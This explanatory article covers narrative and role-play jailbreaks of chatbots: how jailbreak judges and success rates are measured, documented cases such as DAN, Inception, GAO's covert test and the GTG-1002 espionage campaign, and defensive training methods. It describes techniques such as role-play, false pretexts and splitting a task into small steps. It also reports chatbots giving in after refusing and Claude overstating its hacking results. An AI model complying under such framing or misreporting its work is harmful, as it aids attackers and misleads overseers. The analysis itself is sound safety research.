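Later tests of StrongREJECT gave conflicting results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that it did consistently well on two datasets. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight methods on a different dataset, where StrongREJECT caught only 25.7% of the successful jailbreaks, possibly because its abstract criteria make the judge score cautiously. A judge that works on one dataset may therefore need to be tested again on another.

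An expert could notice an error in a reply, such as too much water in a dough recipe, but few studies use experts because they are expensive and there are thousands of replies to check. The "human labels" in this research mostly come from paid labelers or the researchers, who can tell whether a reply complies but often not whether it would work.

### How judge errors change the rate

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies that people had already labeled. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained for this task, caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models, given short instructions for judging, caught between 5.9% and 64.8% of the harmful replies. The same replies would therefore produce very different success rates depending on the judge.

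Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. But precision depends on what share of the replies are harmful. Gao's figures imply that 270 of the 596 replies were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the others. With the same error rates in the 200-request example, it would flag about 20 of the 21 usable answers and 29 of the other 179 replies. The reported rate would be 24.5%, and multiplying by Gao's precision of 83.5% would lower it only to about 20%, almost twice the true rate of 10.5%.

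Judge errors can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first model and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. The same kind of error could distort a comparison between story and cipher attacks.

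Gao also isolated the effect of fiction by taking replies that each judge had correctly flagged and presenting them as dialogue from a novel, with the harmful part unchanged. The three general-purpose models reversed between 41% and 60% of their verdicts, while the classifier reversed 1.5%. The results for two of the three models are based on only 47 and 16 replies, and Gao didn't try to improve the judging instructions. Putting a sentence of refusal before the text fooled two of the three models even more often, so these judges seem to be sensitive to framing in general. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) also included storytelling among the styles they used to retest safety judges in *Know Thy Judge*.

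Telling a judge to ignore the story and look for usable details may not be enough. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they had learned.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which reports the most pessimistic result. Four common judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of harmful and harmless replies. However, the labels covered only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that judges handle easily. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that three of the common judges agreed with people in 69% to 90% of cases in a small study with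 a more ordinary mix of replies. Both results can be true if judges are good at recognizing refusals but poor at separating real answers from empty ones.

Newer judges still overrate success. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that GPT-5 overrated it by 25% compared with human evaluators, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 15%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, and proposes splitting the judge's decision into simpler tasks. Its method is designed to avoid counting failed jailbreaks as successes, even if it misses some real ones.

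### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether a model complied, even perfectly, doesn't show whether its answer is correct. Schwinn and colleagues, for example, had their labelers count instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, report results for a story-based attack separately but acknowledge that their success rate doesn't show that the answers are correct or usable.

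Jailbreaks may make a model's answers worse. When Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, those best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce poorer answers. Refusals couldn't explain this, because the model would answer even without a jailbreak.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss without judging dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

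tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

If a model normally gets 90% of the problems right and 63% under a jailbreak, the tax is the 27-point drop divided by 90, or 30%. The 63% covers only problems the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Showing the model many examples of forbidden questions with answers reduced its accuracy only slightly. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Its rewriting draws on emotional manipulation as well as fictional scenarios and role-play, so the loss can't be attributed to fiction alone. Attacks with higher success rates didn't reliably cause larger or smaller losses. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers to over 99% of a set of mathematics problems reworded to sound criminal,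 while the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for larger Llama models as for smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study by Anthropic researchers (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this no longer holds for stronger models. The researchers tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%.

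Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which a weaker model may fail to decode. The results for the other nine are more relevant to stories. Jailbreaks based on role-play and on planted instructions reduced Haiku 4.5's performance much more than that of the stronger models, with only single-digit losses for Sonnet 4 and above. This makes sense, since a model that can follow a plot easily has plenty of ability left to answer the question.

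Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues put each question into a fixed template, which leaves its content intact, while PAIR rewrites the question and can muddle it. They also tried ten ways of asking under each jailbreak and kept the best score, to imitate a persistent attacker. Questions that needed more reasoning still had a higher tax, and in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out itself, the average loss was 40%.

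Both studies used harmless questions as stand-ins, and the answers were numbers or multiple-choice letters. Neither shows whether technical details stay correct when a model turns them into dialogue. A model writing a scene may invent a plausible number to complete it, and these tests wouldn't detect that. Still, Zhu and colleagues are probably right that developers shouldn't count on jailbroken answers being bad, especially as models improve.

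### Repeated attempts

A person who gets a refusal can try again. If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A model that seems safe on a single try may therefore not be safe against someone who tries many times.

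This also makes many published comparisons unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that credited one attack with a success if any of 392 replies worked, and gave its rival a single reply. In their own experiment, they sent plain requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the software set to choose words more randomly than usual. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% with about as many tries, though with a different judge. (These were the 160 requests that included the dating apps.)

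The 87% figure may not hold for a particular request, because 2% is usually an average over many requests. Suppose half the requests have a 4% chance of success per try and the model never answers the other half. The average is still 2%, but after 100 tries only about 49% of the requests would have succeeded. A long run of failures is then evidence that the request is one the model never answers, so each failure should lower our estimate for the next try.

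Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that success over many tries rose roughly as a power law, more slowly than the formula predicts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but notes that averaging over requests with different chances of success can produce such a curve.

The tries may also be too similar. If the software always picks the most likely token, sending the same prompt 100 times should give the same reply 100 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a figure for many tries is meaningful only if the tries differ from one another. Within one conversation, an early refusal stays in the transcript and may make the next one more likely. A company can also close the account. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study because sending them harmful text so often led to account closures.

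Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, there is a 63% chance that it will count at least one of 100 harmless replies as a success. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the most tries had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false flags. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

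A real user has a similar difficulty. Someone who gets 100 versions of a recipe, of which two are correct, still has to work out which two, and a person who could do that easily might not have needed the chatbot.

### What an ordinary search would have found

To know how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, we also need to know what the same person could have found without it. Nikolić and colleagues mention that this is often unclear, but they measured lost accuracy instead. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. That made the replies easy to check and safe to publish, but it also means a perfect StrongREJECT score doesn't show that the model supplied anything hard to find.

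A proper comparison would randomly assign people with similar knowledge to use either a search engine alone or a search engine plus the jailbroken model. Both groups would get the same task and the same time, and experts who didn't know which tools each person had used would mark the results. The difference between the groups' scores would measure what the jailbreak added. Such a study is much more expensive than running 200 requests through a judge, and for dangerous subjects the task would have to be a harmless substitute.

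A rival couldn't find the bakery's house rye recipe by searching, so a leak would give him all of it, while a story containing an ordinary rye recipe would give him only what he could find in any cookbook. Dangerous information often falls between these cases because pieces of it are public but scattered or hard to follow. A chatbot might add little by repeating one of those pieces but a lot by explaining how they fit together or why an attempt went wrong. Most tests score a single reply, so they would miss much of that help.

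## Documented cases in tests and in real use

Most of the studies described so far sent prepared requests to a model and counted the answers. In the cases below, someone usually wanted one particular thing and kept changing the approach until a chatbot supplied it. These cases better show what a persistent person can obtain, but many rest on a single organisation's account. A case can also be good evidence that a chatbot supplied something harmful but weak evidence that a story was the reason.

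### DAN, the grandmother and their successors

The DAN persona, short for "Do Anything Now", appeared on Reddit in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users told ChatGPT to play a chatbot with no rules and posted screenshots of the replies, which included crude jokes, invented news and advice that ChatGPT normally declined to give. OpenAI changed its models so that the popular versions of the prompt stopped working, and users wrote new ones through much of 2023. Because so many people copied DAN almost word for word, developers could easily identify the prompts they needed to train their models to resist.

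The grandmother jailbreak spread in April 2023. Users asked a chatbot to play a grandmother they missed and tell a bedtime story containing dangerous information. In the best-known example, Clyde, a chatbot that the messaging service Discord had built on an OpenAI model, described how to make an incendiary weapon. The evidence was a set of screenshots, and nobody seems to have publicly checked whether the instructions were correct. Discord shut Clyde down that December but didn't attribute the decision to jailbreaks.

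In June 2023, users reported that a milder version of the story had led ChatGPT and Google's Bard to give out Windows licence keys. The screenshots looked like a serious leak, but the keys were nearly worthless because they were generic ones, which let a person install Windows but not activate it. The case shows why it is important to check what a model has revealed.

In early 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried a range of jailbreaks on 17 chatbot products. DAN had become much less effective by then, but storytelling still worked. Developers may have trained their models to resist familiar jailbreaks, which would help more against DAN, a specific text, than against new stories, which can have any plot, characters and wording. Unit 42 didn't name the products, so their developers had no public findings about them to respond to. A year later, *From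 Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reported that a story-based attack still worked on models from nine developers.

### An invented world and a password stealer

The clearest case of a story producing something usable is in *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor*, which the security company Cato Networks published on 18 March 2025. It reports that one of the company's researchers got ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek to write an infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords, in this case from the Chrome browser. He had built a detailed fictional world that gave each chatbot a role, tasks and challenges, a technique Cato calls "Immersive World".

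This was openly presented as fiction, but the program, like the baker's recipe, works just as well outside the story.

Code is also much easier to check than chemistry. A user can run several versions of a program on a spare computer with a made-up password, and if one fails, the chatbot can use the error message to correct it. Wrong answers are therefore a weaker safeguard for software than for chemistry.

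Cato's conclusion that people with no knowledge can now write malware goes further than the evidence. The researcher had never written malware before, as Cato stresses, but he works in threat intelligence, which means studying attackers and their tools. He presumably knew what an infostealer has to do and could recognize one that worked. A real beginner might have given up earlier or accepted a program that did nothing.

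Cato, which sells protection against this sort of attack, ran the test itself in a controlled environment. It told reporters that Microsoft and OpenAI had acknowledged receiving its findings and that DeepSeek hadn't replied. Cato doesn't compare the result with what the researcher could have found or bought elsewhere. Criminals already sell infostealers to one another, so the chatbots may not have given him much that he couldn't have bought.

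### The same fiction on eight services

Five weeks later, a public warning suggested that the problem was industry-wide. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University collects reports of security flaws, notifies the companies responsible and then publishes a note. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) covers two jailbreaks that outside researchers had reported. Only one, named "Inception", depended on fiction. It asked the chatbot to imagine a scenario and then moved the conversation into a second scenario inside the first.

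The Center lists eight services affected by this jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. It says the jailbreak could lead to instructions on subjects such as controlled substances, weapons, phishing emails and malware. The Center rates the jailbreak's severity as low on its own, but was concerned that almost the same wording worked on all eight services, which it took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

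The competing objectives hypothesis may explain this. The companies train their models separately but towards similar goals, so a prompt that sets those goals against each other in one model could easily do so in another. The Center's note has too little detail to test this idea, since it leaves out the number of attempts, the success rates and any sample answers.

The developers' responses are also hard to establish. The Center contacted most of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It reports that various affected vendors had made statements and changed their services, but it prints a statement only from DeepSeek and lists the status of the other six companies on its vendor list as unknown.

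DeepSeek issued a partial denial. The example sent to the company apparently included what looked like its chatbot's system prompt and internal settings. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, and that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. The Center therefore recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same note includes it among the affected services. Both entries make sense if DeepSeek accepted that the story had got past its restrictions and disputed only that the chatbot had revealed anything secret.

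### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

The audit office GAO ran the most thoroughly checked test, but it is also the one in which it is hardest to tell how much stories contributed. GAO dated its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 16 October 2026 and released it to the public on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold hearings on AI safety when she takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January.

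GAO and its experts chose two scenarios: a bombing that would kill or injure many people and an attack on the power grid that would damage the economy. Investigators selected the four most used chatbots as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO labeled the chatbots A to D in its published results, so readers can't tell which one gave which answers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the versions were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

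According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), the investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with ready-made prompts from the standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the previous answer. They planned to stop a test when a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

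Because the ready-made prompts all failed, a study that used only those prompts would have reported an attack success rate of 0% for each of the four chatbots, and a reader might have concluded that they were all safe. Published prompts become less effective over time, as DAN did, because developers can train models against them. A person who adapts to each refusal poses a different threat, which most benchmarks don't test.

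### What the investigators obtained, and who checked it

All four chatbots refused at first, but each supplied usable information in less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Two chatbots gave information about building and using an explosive device, and two about attacking the grid. All four suggested a method and specific targets, and three also suggested when to act.

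GAO had people check the chatbots' answers instead of leaving this to an automatic judge. Brinsa reports that investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electricity companies. They also visited suggested locations and confirmed that suggested materials were on sale. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the commander confirmed the device would detonate. Almost no jailbreak research includes a check by someone with that kind of expertise.

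The investigators built nothing, and they couldn't verify every step. GAO uses "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, and it doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

The answers contained mistakes. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes one chatbot that put roads in the wrong place and another that overlooked high walls. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bombing plans had no such errors, which seems too generous. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event, and only the two chatbots in the bombing scenario proposed exact dates. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions. An attacker could correct a wrong date fairly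 easily, so such a mistake offers little protection.

### How much of it was role-play?

GAO says only that its investigators used common techniques for getting past safeguards. According to Homeland Security Newswire, these included role-playing, encoding a request, disguising a harmful request as a legitimate one, and approaching it in small steps, all of which GAO catalogues. But IBTimes UK and MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) both report that GAO withheld its prompts and methods. Nobody outside GAO and perhaps the companies can say which technique worked on which chatbot, or whether any of the successful prompts contained a story.

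The public comments point towards false pretext more than fiction. In a letter to GAO quoted by WFTV, Anthropic accepts that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Walsh making a similar point, that the technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question. These remarks are too general to settle the matter, and false pretext and fiction often occur together.

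GAO's test showed that a patient person using ordinary techniques, including role-play, could get past the safeguards of chatbots from four leading companies. Because GAO sensibly withheld the prompts, researchers can't use the test to judge how well narrative jailbreaks work.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic raised several objections to the test and told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings. A company official asks in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* for any further detail GAO can share, so that Anthropic can reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. The request is reasonable, and GAO could in principle meet it privately without publishing the prompts.

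Anthropic also argued that readers shouldn't compare the chatbots because they were tested with different scenarios, and GAO agreed. MeriTalk reports that GAO also accepted that the tests captured a single point in time and involved too few trials for statistical significance. Each chatbot was tested once. Even if all four tests had been repetitions of the same test, a method that works half the time would succeed all four times in about 6% of cases. The results therefore show that this can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would.

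In its most important objection, reported by FedScoop, Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no baseline without a model and so could not measure how much the chatbots helped users. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of the investigation, IBTimes UK reports.

Without a group that used only a search engine, nobody can tell from the test whether 12 hours with a chatbot beats 12 hours without one. But GAO had set out to describe how someone could misuse these products, which doesn't require a comparison. The missing group is a bigger problem for the claims that others have based on the test. Walsh told Cybernews that AI makes it easier for people to do terrible things to each other, which may well be true, but the test didn't measure whether it does.

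### OpenAI's objections

According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI argued that GAO didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions to the plans from information provided by the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk says the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO's summary, by contrast, describes the chatbots as generating the plans.

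This matters for judging the danger, because a chatbot that supplies a few facts to a trained investigator, who knows what to ask and how to combine the answers, contributes less than one that leads a beginner through the whole plan. The investigators pretended to know little about AI, but they still knew how to investigate crime. GAO answered that its description of the methodology contained additional information, and that ChatGPT had eventually provided information someone could use in an attack.

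Brinsa reports that OpenAI also reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the conversations itself and found three (about 0.9%) that fell short of its current policy. FedScoop also reports Walsh's account of what an unnamed company told GAO. The company's representatives described the responses to more than 300 prompts as roughly one third harmless answers, one third refusals and one third redirections to something safer. The company appears to be OpenAI, given the similar numbers.

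GAO got what it wanted from these conversations even though the failure rate was only 0.9%. The three failing responses may have contained everything that mattered, in which case OpenAI's policy correctly prohibited them and the model failed to follow it. Or the useful information may have been spread over many responses that were each acceptable on their own, as when five stories about baking together reveal a recipe. These explanations would call for quite different remedies, and the published information doesn't show which is right.

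OpenAI then sent the requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model refused the prompts behind the three faulty responses and, in general, gave more refusals and safer alternatives. No outsider has checked this. The retest was also easier than the original test, in which GAO's investigators wrote each message in reaction to what the older model had just said. They would have tried something else if the newer model had refused. Refusing old prompts shows some improvement, but the results with ready-made prompts in the spring had already shown that such refusals can be weak evidence of safety.

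The letter also cites OpenAI's policy that a model should refuse to help when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context. The policy is sensible for honest users, but the user supplies most of the context, so a person who gives a false purpose or a fictional setting changes the evidence the model uses to decide.

### Replies from Google and SpaceXAI

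Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models and said it continues to improve its models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had strengthened its training and moderation since the test. According to FedScoop, the company also said that it moderates accounts differently by type, and that the paid American accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones. The Grok result might therefore not apply to free accounts, though someone planning an attack could easily buy a monthly subscription.

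All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. This is plausible, as each has released newer models, but no one has repeated GAO's test to check. The companies' other defences had little effect on the outcome. One suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

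### An espionage campaign

Unlike investigators who test chatbots, people who misuse them have no reason to publish what they find, so evidence about real use comes mainly from developers' records, security companies and court filings.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes a hacking operation that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed the activity that September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic says that a small number of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

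The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were carrying out defensive tests. This was a false pretext because they presented the claim as true, although Anthropic describes it as role-play and Claude did receive a role.

The pretext of security testing is hard to defend against because it is often true. Security companies break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses, and they use the same tools as criminals. A model that refused all such work would mostly inconvenience defenders.

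The role doesn't fully explain why Claude complied, because the operators also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that looked routine when Claude received them one at a time. Anthropic's account doesn't show how Claude would have responded to the same tasks without the role, or to the role if it had seen the whole plan.

Anthropic says it banned the accounts, notified the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. It is the only source for most of the story. Its access to the conversations gives it better evidence than any outsider has, but some security researchers complained that it had published no technical indicators that would let them check its claims. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work. This counts in favour of the company's candour, because these failures made the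 operation less impressive.

### The reported breach in Mexico

In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies over about a month, beginning in December 2025. The findings came from Gambit Security, an Israeli company that had studied the hacker's conversations with the chatbot. Gambit said the hacker took around 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records.

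The hacker reportedly gave Claude the role of an expert hacker and falsely claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays people to report flaws in its systems. Claude objected at first that some requests looked malicious, but later complied.

Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. The hacker had also used ChatGPT, and OpenAI said its models had refused the requests that broke its rules. Anthropic's response supports the claim that somebody misused Claude. The extent of the damage is less certain, because Jalisco's state government denied that the hacker had breached its systems, and Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access.

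Claude's early objections resemble the pattern in GAO's test. A refusal at the start of a conversation is weak evidence that later replies will be safe. A developer who checked only first replies would have missed both cases.

### A fictional purpose in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information about suicide, and that he got past its warnings in part by saying his questions were for a piece of fiction. They also allege that ChatGPT itself had suggested this kind of explanation.

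OpenAI denied responsibility in the answer it filed that November. It said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass its safeguards. It also said the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. In a public post on the day the family sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

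A complaint and an answer each give one side's case, but their disagreement about the pretext matters. If the chatbot offered the pretext before the user did, it is harder to say that the user then circumvented a safeguard. If he was already looking for a way around the warnings, OpenAI's description is more convincing, although a company that offers its product to teenagers can expect some of them to do this.

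The pretext here was his stated reason for asking, which could have been true. Most people who say they are writing a story about suicide really are, and a model that always refused them would fail many writers. But a model should give a stated fictional purpose much less weight when earlier messages in the conversation indicate that the person may be in danger.

Asking whether the user could have found the same thing with an ordinary search is also less useful here than it is for a password stealer. The way a chatbot responds to someone in distress can matter at that moment even if every fact in the reply is public.

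### How strong the evidence is

Each case in the table has two grades, one for whether a chatbot supplied something harmful and one for whether a story or an assigned role was the reason. A strong grade requires a check by someone who is qualified to judge the answer and independent of the person who obtained it.

| Case | Kind of premise | Who checked the result | Evidence of harmful output | Evidence that the premise caused it |
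|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, 2022–2023 | Persona without rules | Users, then academic researchers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Grandmother story, 2023 | Declared fiction | Users, through screenshots | Weak | Weak |
| Unit 42's tests, 2025 | Several, including storytelling | Unit 42 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Immersive World, 2025 | Declared fiction | Cato Networks | Moderate | Moderate, with no published comparison without the story |
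| Inception, 2025 | Declared fiction | No published check | Weak | Weak |
| Covert test, 2026 | Unknown mixture of techniques | GAO, with outside experts | Strong | Unknown |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | False pretext | Anthropic | Moderate | Weak, because the operators also split up the tasks |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–2026 | Persona and false pretext | Gambit Security, with partial confirmation from Anthropic | Moderate | Weak |
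| *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed 2025 | Claimed fictional purpose | The parties to the lawsuit | Disputed | Disputed |

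## Training a model to keep its limits in any role

In several documented cases, a chatbot refused at first and later complied. Some developers and researchers are trying to build models whose limits stay the same whatever character they play. They have to decide what a model should do in a story, then find a way to make it do that reliably.

### Developers' written rules for fiction

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company also uses to train Claude.

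OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business that runs the product, then the user's. An instruction to stay in character comes from a business or a user, so OpenAI's rules override it when the two conflict. One such rule limits detailed, actionable help with seriously harmful activities. In an example from the 2025 edition, a user wants a scene about a teacher making illegal drugs. The model should write the scene but leave out the details that would make it a working recipe.

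Anthropic's approach to role-play relies more on Claude's own character. Claude can take on other voices, as an actor does, but its values are supposed to stay the same in every role. Anthropic also sets a few hard constraints, including that Claude should never give significant help with a bioweapons attack. Outside these constraints, Claude is supposed to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone is using it as a cover to get harmful information.

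The constitution also says that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona", according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The word "sincerely" matters in fiction because one character can ask another whether he is human without the user wanting a real answer.

The two documents lead to the same result for the story about the baker, but they might differ more when the harm doesn't come from instructions. The drug-making example, for instance, doesn't help a model decide how a convincing bigot should talk, although the Model Spec has other rules about hateful content. The question of what a decent actor would agree to perform applies to more situations, but two people could easily answer it differently.

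OpenAI also sets stricter limits for teenagers, including on romantic role-play, and these limits apply even when the user calls the conversation fictional. An August 2026 update listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* clarified the rules on relational interactions with teens.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models do behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec.

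### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safety training used to mostly teach models to help fully with allowed requests and refuse forbidden ones. This works poorly for stories, because the same request can lead to a harmless scene or one that contains harmful instructions.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a different method with GPT-5, called safe completions. It trains the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules, and judges the text the model produces instead of trying to classify the user's intent. During training, the model gets one score for helpfulness and another for safety, and its reward is the two multiplied together:

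reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. The story with the baker's real quantities might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.2. The story in which the apprentice learns by touch might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.9. The model therefore learns to write the story without the recipe.

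OpenAI reported that the method made GPT-5 safer and more helpful than a model trained to refuse, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. GPT-5's mistakes were also usually less serious. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they weren't specifically about fiction.

Safe completions suit narrative jailbreaks in principle, because the danger lies in the information the finished text contains. But the scoring model has the same difficulties as other automatic judges, and scoring each reply separately can miss a recipe spread across several replies. GAO's investigators also reportedly got past the safeguards of a GPT-5 model, so the method doesn't stop every determined user.

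### Using the plain answer as a teacher

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, use a model's answer to a plain request to correct the answer it gives in character. They call the method Persona-Invariant Alignment. Its premise is that a character should affect how a model talks, but not whether it responds safely to a harmful request. If p is the persona and q is the harmful request, the aim is

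P(safe answer | p, q) ≈ P(safe answer | q)

for every persona. In a plain-language summary of the paper, they compare the model to a responsible person, who wouldn't help build a bomb whether someone asked nicely, rudely or through a role-play.

A program searches for character descriptions that get past the model's current safety training. The researchers then train the model to resist those descriptions, and they repeat the process over several rounds.

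To bring the two answers together, they use KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each possible outcome y, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by the first:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. Without a persona, it refuses 90% of the time, and as a villain it refuses 30% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

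0.9 · log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.99 − 0.19 ≈ 0.79

If training raises the villain's refusal rate to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A real model chooses among a huge number of possible replies instead of two, but the divergence works the same way.

The divergence would also fall if the model became as compliant without the persona as with it. To prevent this, the researchers make the method one-sided. They hold the plain answer fixed when they calculate the correction, so the penalty only pulls the persona's answer towards the plain one.

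The order of P and Q matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. With the plain answer first, the model gets a large penalty if the persona makes any of its usual plain replies very unlikely. The researchers worried that the reverse order would leave the model with a single stock refusal. However, their mathematical argument that the penalty limits a persona's influence applies to the reverse order, so it motivates the method but doesn't prove that the version they used has the same effect.

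Training a model to copy its plain answer can't make it safer than it already is without a persona. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave unsafe answers to 32.9% of the requests in one collection even without one. The researchers therefore combined the penalty with two kinds of training that are more common. One taught the model to prefer safe replies over harmful ones, using 20,000 pairs, half of them involving personas. The other used 15,000 examples of ordinary tasks and harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

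The table gives the average attack success rate over seven collections of harmful requests, using personas that weren't in the training data.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Preference training only | 44.7% | 15.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Both, without the KL penalty | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| Both, with the KL penalty | 5.4% | 5.2% |

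The full method worked best, but most of the improvement came from the training other than the penalty. That training lowered the attack success rate against Qwen by 50.2 points, and adding the penalty lowered it by another 4.5. The penalty is still useful because it stopped almost half of the remaining successful attacks.

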